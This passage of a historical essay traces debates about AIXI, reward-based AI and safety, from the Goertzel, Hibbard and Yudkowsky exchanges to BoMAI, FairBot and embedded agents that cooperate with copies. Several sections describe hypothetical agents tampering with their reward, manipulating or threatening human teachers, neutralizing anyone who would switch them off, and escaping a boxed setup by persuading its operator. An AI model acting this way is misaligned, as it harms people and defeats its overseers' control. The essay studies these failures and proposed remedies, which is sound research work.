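Goertzel agreed that AI morality was a deep and nonobvious challenge, that Yudkowsky had done a great job of demonstrating this, and that a silent catastrophe could clearly happen. But he said that nothing he had read by Yudkowsky led to even an intuitive estimate of how probable such a catastrophe was, and he denied that any of the published writings ruled out a significant chance of AI morality going right by accident.

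Goertzel did not rule out that safe progress might someday turn out to require a systematic theory. He was unsure whether anyone could formulate one with what was then known about AGI, and he expected to learn more mainly by experimenting with AGI systems. Legg had higher hopes for mathematics, but Goertzel thought it would become really useful only once it developed together with practical work.

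Yudkowsky admitted that the published writings did not show it. His conclusion rested on a theory he had not written down, which was "too simple to be explained in anything shorter than a book". According to this theory, a morally good AI must contain a critical string of information that is far too long to occur by chance and has to come from existing humans, or from repeating human evolution in infeasible detail. An AI that merely refrained from killing everyone would be about as hard to build. Yudkowsky added that nobody could formally prove that a given project would fail silently, because that depends on the mistakes people make. However, every mistake about AI morality he had seen so far could cause a silent failure.

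The argument about chance is sound if the string really is long, but Goertzel was not proposing to pick bits at random. Teaching is a way to transfer information from humans, which is one of the two routes Yudkowsky's theory allows. The important question is whether rewards and corrections transfer the right information or only teach the AI to look good, and the example of the selfish AI is much more relevant to that question than the length of the string.

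Yudkowsky also told Goertzel how people should treat an expert whose reasoning they cannot follow. He wrote that people evolved in tribes without physicists, so they react to such an expert as they would to a witch doctor. He said they should instead estimate how likely the expert is to be working from a consistent body of theory, check the conclusions they can, and use the results to decide how far to trust the rest. They should also consider that the expert may be fooling them.

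Even by these rules, Goertzel had little reason to accept the conclusion about morality. Yudkowsky offered the clone challenge as a sample to check, but being right about how AIXI plays against its copy would not make him right about how much information a moral AI needs. His example of distant expertise was international politics, where he could neither follow the experts nor trust their motives, and he wrote, "I end up not knowing". Goertzel was in much the same position with the unpublished theory.

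Seven years later Goertzel had not changed his mind. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he separated the claim that advanced AI is a potential risk to human existence from the much stronger "Scary Idea" that building it without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had still not seen a clear logical argument for the strong claim, so he tried to construct one himself. Luke Muehlhauser, who was by then running the Singularity Institute, opened *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) by listing points on which he and Goertzel seemed to agree, including that humans are on a risky course in general.

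### Hibbard's defence of reinforcement learning

Hibbard had a more definite proposal than Goertzel. He wanted to build superintelligent machines and use human happiness to reinforce their behaviour. In December 2002 Yudkowsky had argued that as soon as such a machine could modify itself, it would freeze its goals by deleting its reinforcement system, because any change to its goals would be harmful by the standard of its present ones. Hibbard answered with his remark about credit assignment, but Yudkowsky couldn't see what difference it made. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply to AIXI, because Hutter's formula fixes its goal. Rewards teach AIXI about its environment but never change what it is trying to maximize.

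The exchange resumed on 9 May 2003, when Hibbard argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that corporations and governments would give the most powerful AIs their own values, such as profit or military power. He thought only democratic regulation could protect everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world and that the problem is people doing it by accident. He was most afraid of people with enough computing power to "brute-force AI" without understanding it.

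The next day Hibbard wrote that safety should come from an AI's values, and that its learning and reasoning need only be accurate. The initial values could be simple. A baby loves its mother because of touch, warmth and milk, and as it learns about the world those values grow into a richer set of values about her. He expected the same of any truly intelligent AI.

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation. Hibbard proposed that any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10^15 operations per second, must have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts would train a program to recognize happiness from facial expressions, voices and body language. Yudkowsky answered that a euphoria drug would satisfy this rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He said the AI would appear to work as long as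 it could not replace humans or calculated that it would lose the fight. He called this "a nice, invisible, silent kill" and Hibbard's architecture "invariably fatal".

Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind would have a model of the world that equates happiness with things like family life, freedom and friends. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that his model of the world never led him to think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He wrote that prohibiting reinforcement learning "would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence".

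But a reward maximizer uses its model of the world to predict which actions bring reward. It can know that a mannequin feels nothing and still build it if the mannequin fools the program that recognizes happiness. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, missed this when he objected to a later version of the example, in which the AI fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He thought it contradictory that an AI could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. There is no contradiction if the AI can tell them apart but the recognizer can't, which is the point Dai made in 2002. Hibbard was right, though, that even simple networks could learn to distinguish the two, so that particular example is easy to fix.

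Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that his proposal had a different error. The AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He credited Hutter's textbook and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, but Yudkowsky's drug example had made nearly the same point in 2003. Hibbard still rejected the smiley-face argument and now considered it moot.

### Hutter's comparison with hard drugs

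The passage Hibbard cited is in Hutter's 2005 textbook. Hutter wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might raise its reward by manipulating or threatening its human teachers, which he considered a problem with any intelligence superior to humans. He added that if there were no humans to manipulate, AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback. He thought it would probably resist, because hacking was unlikely to improve its long-term survival, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of their long-term consequences.

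Dai had used drugs to illustrate the opposite conclusion. The comparison is reassuring only if seizing the reward makes AIXI neglect everything else, as an addict might. AIXI plans for its total reward up to the horizon, so an AIXI that understood the danger would first secure its power supply and deal with anyone likely to switch it off. This careful seizure is worse for people than the careless kind that Hutter's argument rules out. A commenter on LessWrong gave the example of an asteroid due to hit the machine in 2036. AIXI would build a rocket to deflect it, perhaps after hijacking some factories, and then go back to receiving its maximum reward. The commenter then asked readers to imagine that a human planned to unplug it in 2013.

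Hutter was also unsure whether AIXI would be safe. By one commenter's account, he said at a conference in 2010 that he could prove in some cases, but not all, that AIXI would leave its reward alone. In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had realized, after talking to people from the Singularity Institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. A LessWrong member asked Hutter, who answered, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." Yudkowsky suggested that Hutter tended to unconvince himself of things, but allowed that his own memory might be wrong. A colleague had seemed to support Yudkowsky's account, but was remembering a conversation with Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had worked with Hutter at IDSIA.

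### The demand for a proof

Another commenter complained in 2012 that Yudkowsky had had nine years to prove mathematically that AIXI would do something evil. The commenter said such a proof would instantly change his opinion of the Institute's people from "dilettantes technobabbling" to geniuses. Someone replied that a proof would need a formal definition of what humans want, which is the unsolved part of the problem. That reply doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a proof that AIXI tampers with its reward wouldn't need such a definition.

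A third commenter described a scenario in which AIXI gets reward whenever its camera shows a happy puppy. AIXI will follow the puppy, but if it has a printer and tape, it will print a picture of a happy puppy and tape it over the lens. Critics objected that Hutter's formalism contains no action called "change the input wires". AIXI doesn't need such an action, because the camera and wires are part of the environment, and an environment program can describe how tampering with them changes the percepts. If AIXI's hypotheses predict more total reward from tampering, its formula selects tampering by definition.

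That much is trivial, but it is hard to prove that a real AIXI would come to believe such hypotheses and that acting on them would hurt people. Since AIXI can behave very badly under an unfortunate reference machine, no proof could cover every version of it. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had come closest in 2011, when they showed formally that several kinds of agents, including reward maximizers like AIXI, would control their own inputs if they could.

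### Hutter's later work

By 2018 Hutter was working on remedies. Everitt and Hutter (2018) classified the ways a reinforcement learner can go wrong, including tampering with its own reward, and suggested how to remove each one. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) started from the premise that reinforcement learning produces a useful general AI only if doing the intended task earns more reward than anything else the agent could do. An agent that can take over the world and neutralize people can earn more by controlling its own reward. They called this "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave" and wrote that AIXI eventually degenerates into it. Hutter had now co-written a claim close to the one Yudkowsky made in 2003.

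Their alternative is Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave. BoMAI tries to maximize only the reward in the current episode, and its actions can't affect the outside world until that reward has been given. In the earlier example, AIXI obeyed for 1,000 cycles because it could get more reward afterwards. BoMAI would gain nothing by waiting, since rewards after the episode don't count toward its goal. They argue that it would keep doing its task even if it were omniscient and knew how to seize its reward.

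BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who sometimes chooses its actions for a whole episode. The probability of such an episode is

$$p_{exp}=\min\{1,\ \eta\cdot IG\}$$

where $IG$ is the information BoMAI expects to gain from it and $\eta$ is a constant. BoMAI's initial uncertainty is finite, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain, and the mentor's episodes become ever rarer. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the limit BoMAI earns at least as much per episode as the mentor would.

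The safety result has large gaps. BoMAI is as impossible to run as AIXI, and the result depends on a further assumption about BoMAI's models of the world. The result also holds only in the limit. The follow-up paper *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) offers only informal claims about the period before that, although a silent failure needs to happen only once to do harm. The sealed room also doesn't stop BoMAI from persuading the operator to type a high reward, which was the first danger Hutter's textbook mentioned. The 2021 paper presents AIXI's eventual pursuit of arbitrary power as a straightforward consequence of maximizing reward, without a separate theorem.

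In November 2024 Hutter gave a talk called "ASI Safety via AIXI" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). In *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, he describes AIXI as ideally suited to studying safety rigorously, and warns that very intelligent agents are a potential hazard unless their goals match those of humans. According to *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, a forum thread about the talk, he cited a theorem that an unconstrained AGI would inevitably take control of its own reward. He also discussed a paper on death and suicide he wrote with Jarryd Martin and Tom Everitt. The paper treats death as a reward of zero from then on, so an agent whose rewards are always negative would prefer to die, and one whose rewards are always positive would try to survive. A LessWrong commenter doubted that anyone could build competitive AI systems with explicit reward ranges of this kind.

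## Later work on agents that meet their own copies (2014 to 2026)

Yudkowsky's argument about the clone challenge depended on his claim that AIXI-tl cannot represent an opponent like itself. From 2014 on, others examined that claim, and several built formal agents that can represent their own copies. Getting those agents to cooperate with their copies required further work.

### Does AIXI-tl need a hypothesis about its copy?

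In 2014 Rob Bensinger repeated the claim in a series of posts on LessWrong. He credited Yudkowsky with the general criticism of AIXI but did not list the 2003 thread in his references. Bensinger argued that a human thinks of himself as one mind among many and learns about himself by watching what happens to others. AIXI-tl can't do this, he wrote, because its twin is not among its hypotheses. He limited those hypotheses to size $tl$ and put the size of an AIXI-tl at roughly $t \cdot 2^l$, far above that limit.

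But Hutter's limits apply only to policies, so the universal prior gives some weight to environments that contain an AIXI-tl. Bensinger's claim is therefore false for AIXI-tl as Hutter defined it, though true for AIXI, which no program can reproduce.

A commenter asked why two identical agents couldn't learn to recognize each other anyway. The commenter suggested giving each a camera, letting it move its arms in front of a mirror, lighting up a smiley face whenever it got a reward, and then putting the two in a room together. Another commenter, who had discussed the problem with Hutter, reported that he similarly expected an agent to model its own hardware by watching itself act, much as people see their own hand when they write.

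Three AIXI specialists also commented anonymously. One rejected the requirement that AIXI be in its own hypothesis space, arguing that no agent, human or otherwise, fully understands its own workings. On this view, an agent needs to know only how its observations and rewards depend on its actions, which is what AIXI learns. If someone rewires AIXI's robot after step 718 so that one action has the effect of another, AIXI can treat the result as another computable environment.

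The reply works for an exact copy in a symmetric game, where AIXI can rely on the rule that the other player's move equals its own. But two AIXIs with different reference machines, or with different roles in a game, may make different moves, and there may be no program that predicts either of them. The specialist conceded that AIXI cannot understand a change to its actions that no program can compute, but added that computable agents can't either.

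### A game that AIXI-tl could lose without meeting a copy

The forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes another way to beat AIXI-tl and does not mention the 2003 thread. The method uses a hash function, which scrambles its input and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. In each round the player sees a random-looking 512-bit string $h$ and presses a button marked 0 or 1. Pressing 1 earns a dollar. After either press, the player sees a 256-bit string $s$ whose hash is $h$. The strings do not affect the reward, so a sensible player ignores them and presses 1.

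AIXI should soon do the same. Its best explanation of the history is that someone picks a random $s$, shows its hash, and rewards pressing button 1. AIXI-tl has more trouble because its ratings need a proof. It must choose after seeing the current $h$ but not $s$, and it can't prove that a suitable $s$ exists. At most one 512-bit string in $2^{256}$ is the hash of a 256-bit string. If the current $h$ isn't such a hash, the explanation that fitted every earlier round is wrong. AIXI-tl can't rule this out, so it can't count the reward that the explanation predicts.

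AIXI-tl has to fall back on explanations in which the present round is special. In some of them, pressing button 1 is still rewarded, and in others the payoffs have just switched. Experience can't show which explanation is right because they all match on past rounds. AIXI-tl faces this problem in every round, so with an unlucky reference machine it might press 0 forever.

A commenter objected that AIXI-tl could treat the strings as noise. But an explanation that does so must account for 512 more random bits in each round, so after ten rounds it is $2^{5120}$ times less probable than the one that uses the hash. The post's author answered that a player who learned that the current string was not a valid hash would rightly suspect a new game, and that AIXI-tl reacts the same way when it cannot prove that the string is valid.

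But the argument also leaves out the fact that AIXI-tl runs every program of up to $l$ bits. If $l$ leaves room for a 256-bit string and the code to use it, one of those programs contains the right $s$ by chance. That program can compute the hash, check that it equals $h$, and give a high rating with a proof. In the next round a different program can do so. AIXI-tl loses the game only if the hidden string is too long for a program to contain, or to find within $t$ steps.

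### Cooperation between programs that search for proofs

Proofs can also help a program cooperate with its copy. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz, Yudkowsky and four co-authors studied a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. Their results don't involve AIXI. A simple way to cooperate with a copy is to cooperate only if the opponent's code is identical to one's own, but a program that does this will defect against an opponent whose code differs by one blank line.

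They avoided this with a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Martin Löb had proved a theorem in 1955 that settles what happens: if a formal system can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true", it can also prove $S$. Let $A$ and $B$ be the statements that the first and second FairBot cooperate, and let $\Box$ mean "it is provable that". By the definition of FairBot,

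$$A \leftrightarrow \Box B, \qquad B \leftrightarrow \Box A.$$

If "$A$ and $B$" is provable, then $A$ and $B$ are each provable, so both programs cooperate. The system can prove this, which means that it can prove

$$\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B).$$

It can then prove $A \wedge B$ by Löb's theorem. If both programs search long enough, they find the proofs they need and cooperate.

This derivation doesn't require the two programs to have the same code. Two programmers could write FairBots independently, in different styles, and the programs would still cooperate. As long as its formal system proves only true statements, a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

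FairBot succeeds because it acts on a logical connection between the two players' moves, whereas AIXI treats its opponent's move as fixed. But FairBot does not learn from experience or maximize reward, and it needs its opponent's source code, while AIXI has to infer what its opponent is from its percepts.

### The grain of truth problem

An agent that learns by Bayes's rule will learn to predict its opponent if its prior gives positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if every player in an infinitely repeated game meets this condition and maximizes expected reward, the players approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

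It is hard to give all the players such beliefs at once. If your best strategy is missing from my hypotheses, I can add it, but that may change my own best strategy, which you must then add to your hypotheses, and so on. AIXI fails the condition whenever it meets another AIXI, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI isn't.

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) took up Kalai and Lehrer's problem and illustrated it with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a given round or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever, the best reply to any beliefs about those strategies is another strategy of the same kind. Each player's beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth. If the players also consider Tit for Tat, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider.

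Their general solution uses a device from *Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. It answers questions such as "is the probability that program $T$ outputs 1 greater than $p$?", even if $T$ consults the same oracle. The oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$, which avoids a paradox. A program could ask which of two outputs it is more likely to give and then give the other one, so any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle answers this program by tossing a fair coin, and the program gives each output half the time.

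Leike and colleagues widened AIXI's hypotheses to include every environment that a program can compute with such an oracle. They proved that if a program can approximate a prior over these environments from below, then some program with the oracle can compute the reward-maximizing policy for that prior. The hypotheses therefore include environments that contain other agents of the same kind. They also proved that a program without an oracle can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, although no one can tell how close the approximation is at any point.

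Even with a grain of truth, these agents may play badly if they don't know the rules of the game. In matching pennies, the first player wins if both players show the same side of a coin, and the second wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues describe a game in which the first player repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always shows heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds and could win all of them by always showing heads. But under its prior, any change of plan will probably lead to zero reward forever, so it never tries one. The second player has a similar prior, so it keeps showing heads and losing two rounds in three.

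Agents can avoid this trap by Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting for a while as if it were true. The convergence theorem applies when the game and all the policies are computable with the oracle, and each agent's expected shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks to zero in every environment it considers, as it does with Thompson sampling. Under these conditions, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that an agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response approaches 1.

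Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) expanded and corrected this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They wrote that the 2016 paper, which two of them had co-written, "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supplied a solution for Bayesian players who know which repeated game they are playing.

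These agents can represent and predict opponents as powerful as themselves, but that doesn't make them cooperate in a single round. In both papers, the players choose independently, given what each has seen so far. A best response therefore treats the other player's current move as fixed, and defecting is better. If the players care very little about later rounds, the 2016 theorem implies that each will eventually defect with probability close to 1. Having the same code doesn't help, because two copies that make separate random draws may make different moves.

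### Which failures did Wyeth and Hutter prove?

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, April 2025) examines the common claim that AIXI fails as an embedded agent. It does not cite the 2003 thread. The most direct remedy is to apply Solomonoff's method to the whole history, so that the agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and note that people usually assumed it would fail but had not proved it.

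AIXI's ordinary hypotheses take its actions as given. Joint AIXI's hypotheses also predict them, so each action is evidence about which hypothesis is true. If hypothesis $\nu_i$ starts with weight $w_i$, its weight after history $h$ and action $a$ is

$$w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}.$$

The weights depend on the action, as they did in the rule that Wei Dai had stated on the AGI list.

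Wyeth and Hutter's main negative result concerns a simple environment in which each percept equals the action the agent has just taken, as it does for a player facing an exact copy of itself. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that the joint model gives to the correct percepts shrinks to zero as the agent takes more of those actions. Under AIXI's ordinary model, that probability never falls below a fixed positive number. An agent that predicts its own actions can therefore fail to learn a rule that ordinary AIXI learns easily.

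The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and no program can compute the sequence the adversary needs. But Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

A small repair also removes the failure. Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If they are rescaled to add up to 1, the joint model's probability for the correct next percept approaches 1 in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions, as long as the percepts never stop. Whether something similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

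None of these theorems is about ordinary AIXI destroying itself or how AIXI-tl plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. Wyeth and Hutter thought more highly of AIXI with a reflective oracle, which they called an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embedded agency. In their view, its serious limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat opportunities to improve itself.

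### An agent that treats its own actions as evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, November 2025) describes an agent that predicts its own actions and includes itself among its hypotheses. Hutter was again a co-author. On the problem of playing against a copy, the paper cites a 1979 paper by the philosopher David Lewis and later work, including a 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

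Each of the agent's hypotheses is a "universe", which combines a policy $\pi$ for the agent with an environment $\nu$ that may contain other agents. The agent updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as its percepts. If it believes that another player resembles it, its own decision to cooperate makes it expect the other player to cooperate too. Unlike FairBot, it doesn't need to see the other player's code. Meulemans and colleagues measure how strongly the prior $w$ links a policy to an environment by

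$$S = \log\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

If $S$ is zero for every universe, the agent learns nothing about other players from its own actions. They prove that it then behaves just like an ordinary Bayesian agent, provided that every history is possible in every universe it considers.

Their convergence theorem requires a grain of truth, which here means that the agent's prior gives positive weight to the true universe, including the agent's own policy. The agent's predictions of its actions and percepts then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. They apply this to infinitely repeated games in which the players know their own payoffs and see every move. Each player must also give every history positive probability and play the best response to its beliefs. Then, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, every player's beliefs about the actual course of play are almost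 correct after some finite time.

The theorem allows both cooperation and defection. Meulemans and colleagues adapted reflective oracles to show that suitable beliefs exist for a very wide range of universes. For the same purpose, they also constructed an alternative, a predictor that can reason consistently about programs that use it.

### When two copies start to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues analyzed a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. The agents care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other following the same policy as itself, and probability $1-\alpha$ to the other's policy being drawn independently from the same pool of deterministic policies.

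Let $c$ be the current probability that the other player is a copy, and let $p$ be the probability that an independent player would cooperate. Cooperating earns $2c + 2p(1-c)$ on average, and defecting earns $c + (1+2p)(1-c)$. The difference is $2c - 1$, so the agent cooperates once $c$ is above one half, whatever $p$ is.

Suppose both have defected for $k$ rounds, and let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy from the pool would do so against a defector. A pair of copies produces this history with probability $m_k$, because it takes only one such policy. Two independent players produce it with probability $m_k^2$. By Bayes's rule,

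$$c = \frac{\alpha m_k}{\alpha m_k + (1-\alpha)m_k^2} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)m_k},$$

which is above one half when

$$\alpha > \frac{m_k}{1+m_k}.$$

For example, let $\alpha$ be 0.1, so the agents cooperate once $m_k$ is below 1/9. Suppose 5 percent of the pool always defects against a defector and half of the other remaining policies drop out each round. Then $m_k$ falls from 1 to 0.525, 0.288, 0.169 and 0.109, so the agents defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth round on. If 20 percent of the pool always defects, $m_k$ never falls below 0.2, and the agents defect forever.

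The agents in the first case start cooperating without first testing whether the other will follow. Ordinary AIXI would need such a test because it doesn't try to explain its own moves. The embedded agent tries to explain both its own moves and the other agent's, and a single shared policy explains two identical records better than two independent policies do.

Whether an agent cooperates with its copy therefore depends largely on $\alpha$. Meulemans and colleagues argue that $\alpha$ should be large, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always links policies and environments to some degree. But the link may be too weak to pass the threshold, so the proof doesn't guarantee that every such agent will cooperate with its copy.

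The agents' cooperation also depends on the decision rule. Meulemans and colleagues used evidential decision theory, which lets an agent treat its own action as evidence about the other player's. Under causal decision theory, the agent would ignore that evidence and expect defecting to earn 1 point more than cooperating, even if it were certain that it faced a copy. They chose evidential decision theory because it opens new ways for agents to cooperate and because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. Someone who thinks it irrational to cooperate with a copy would not accept the first reason. They did not consider functional decision theory because it is hard to formalize in their setting. Yudkowsky and Soares had proposed that theory in 2017, and it resembles Yudkowsky's Golden Law.
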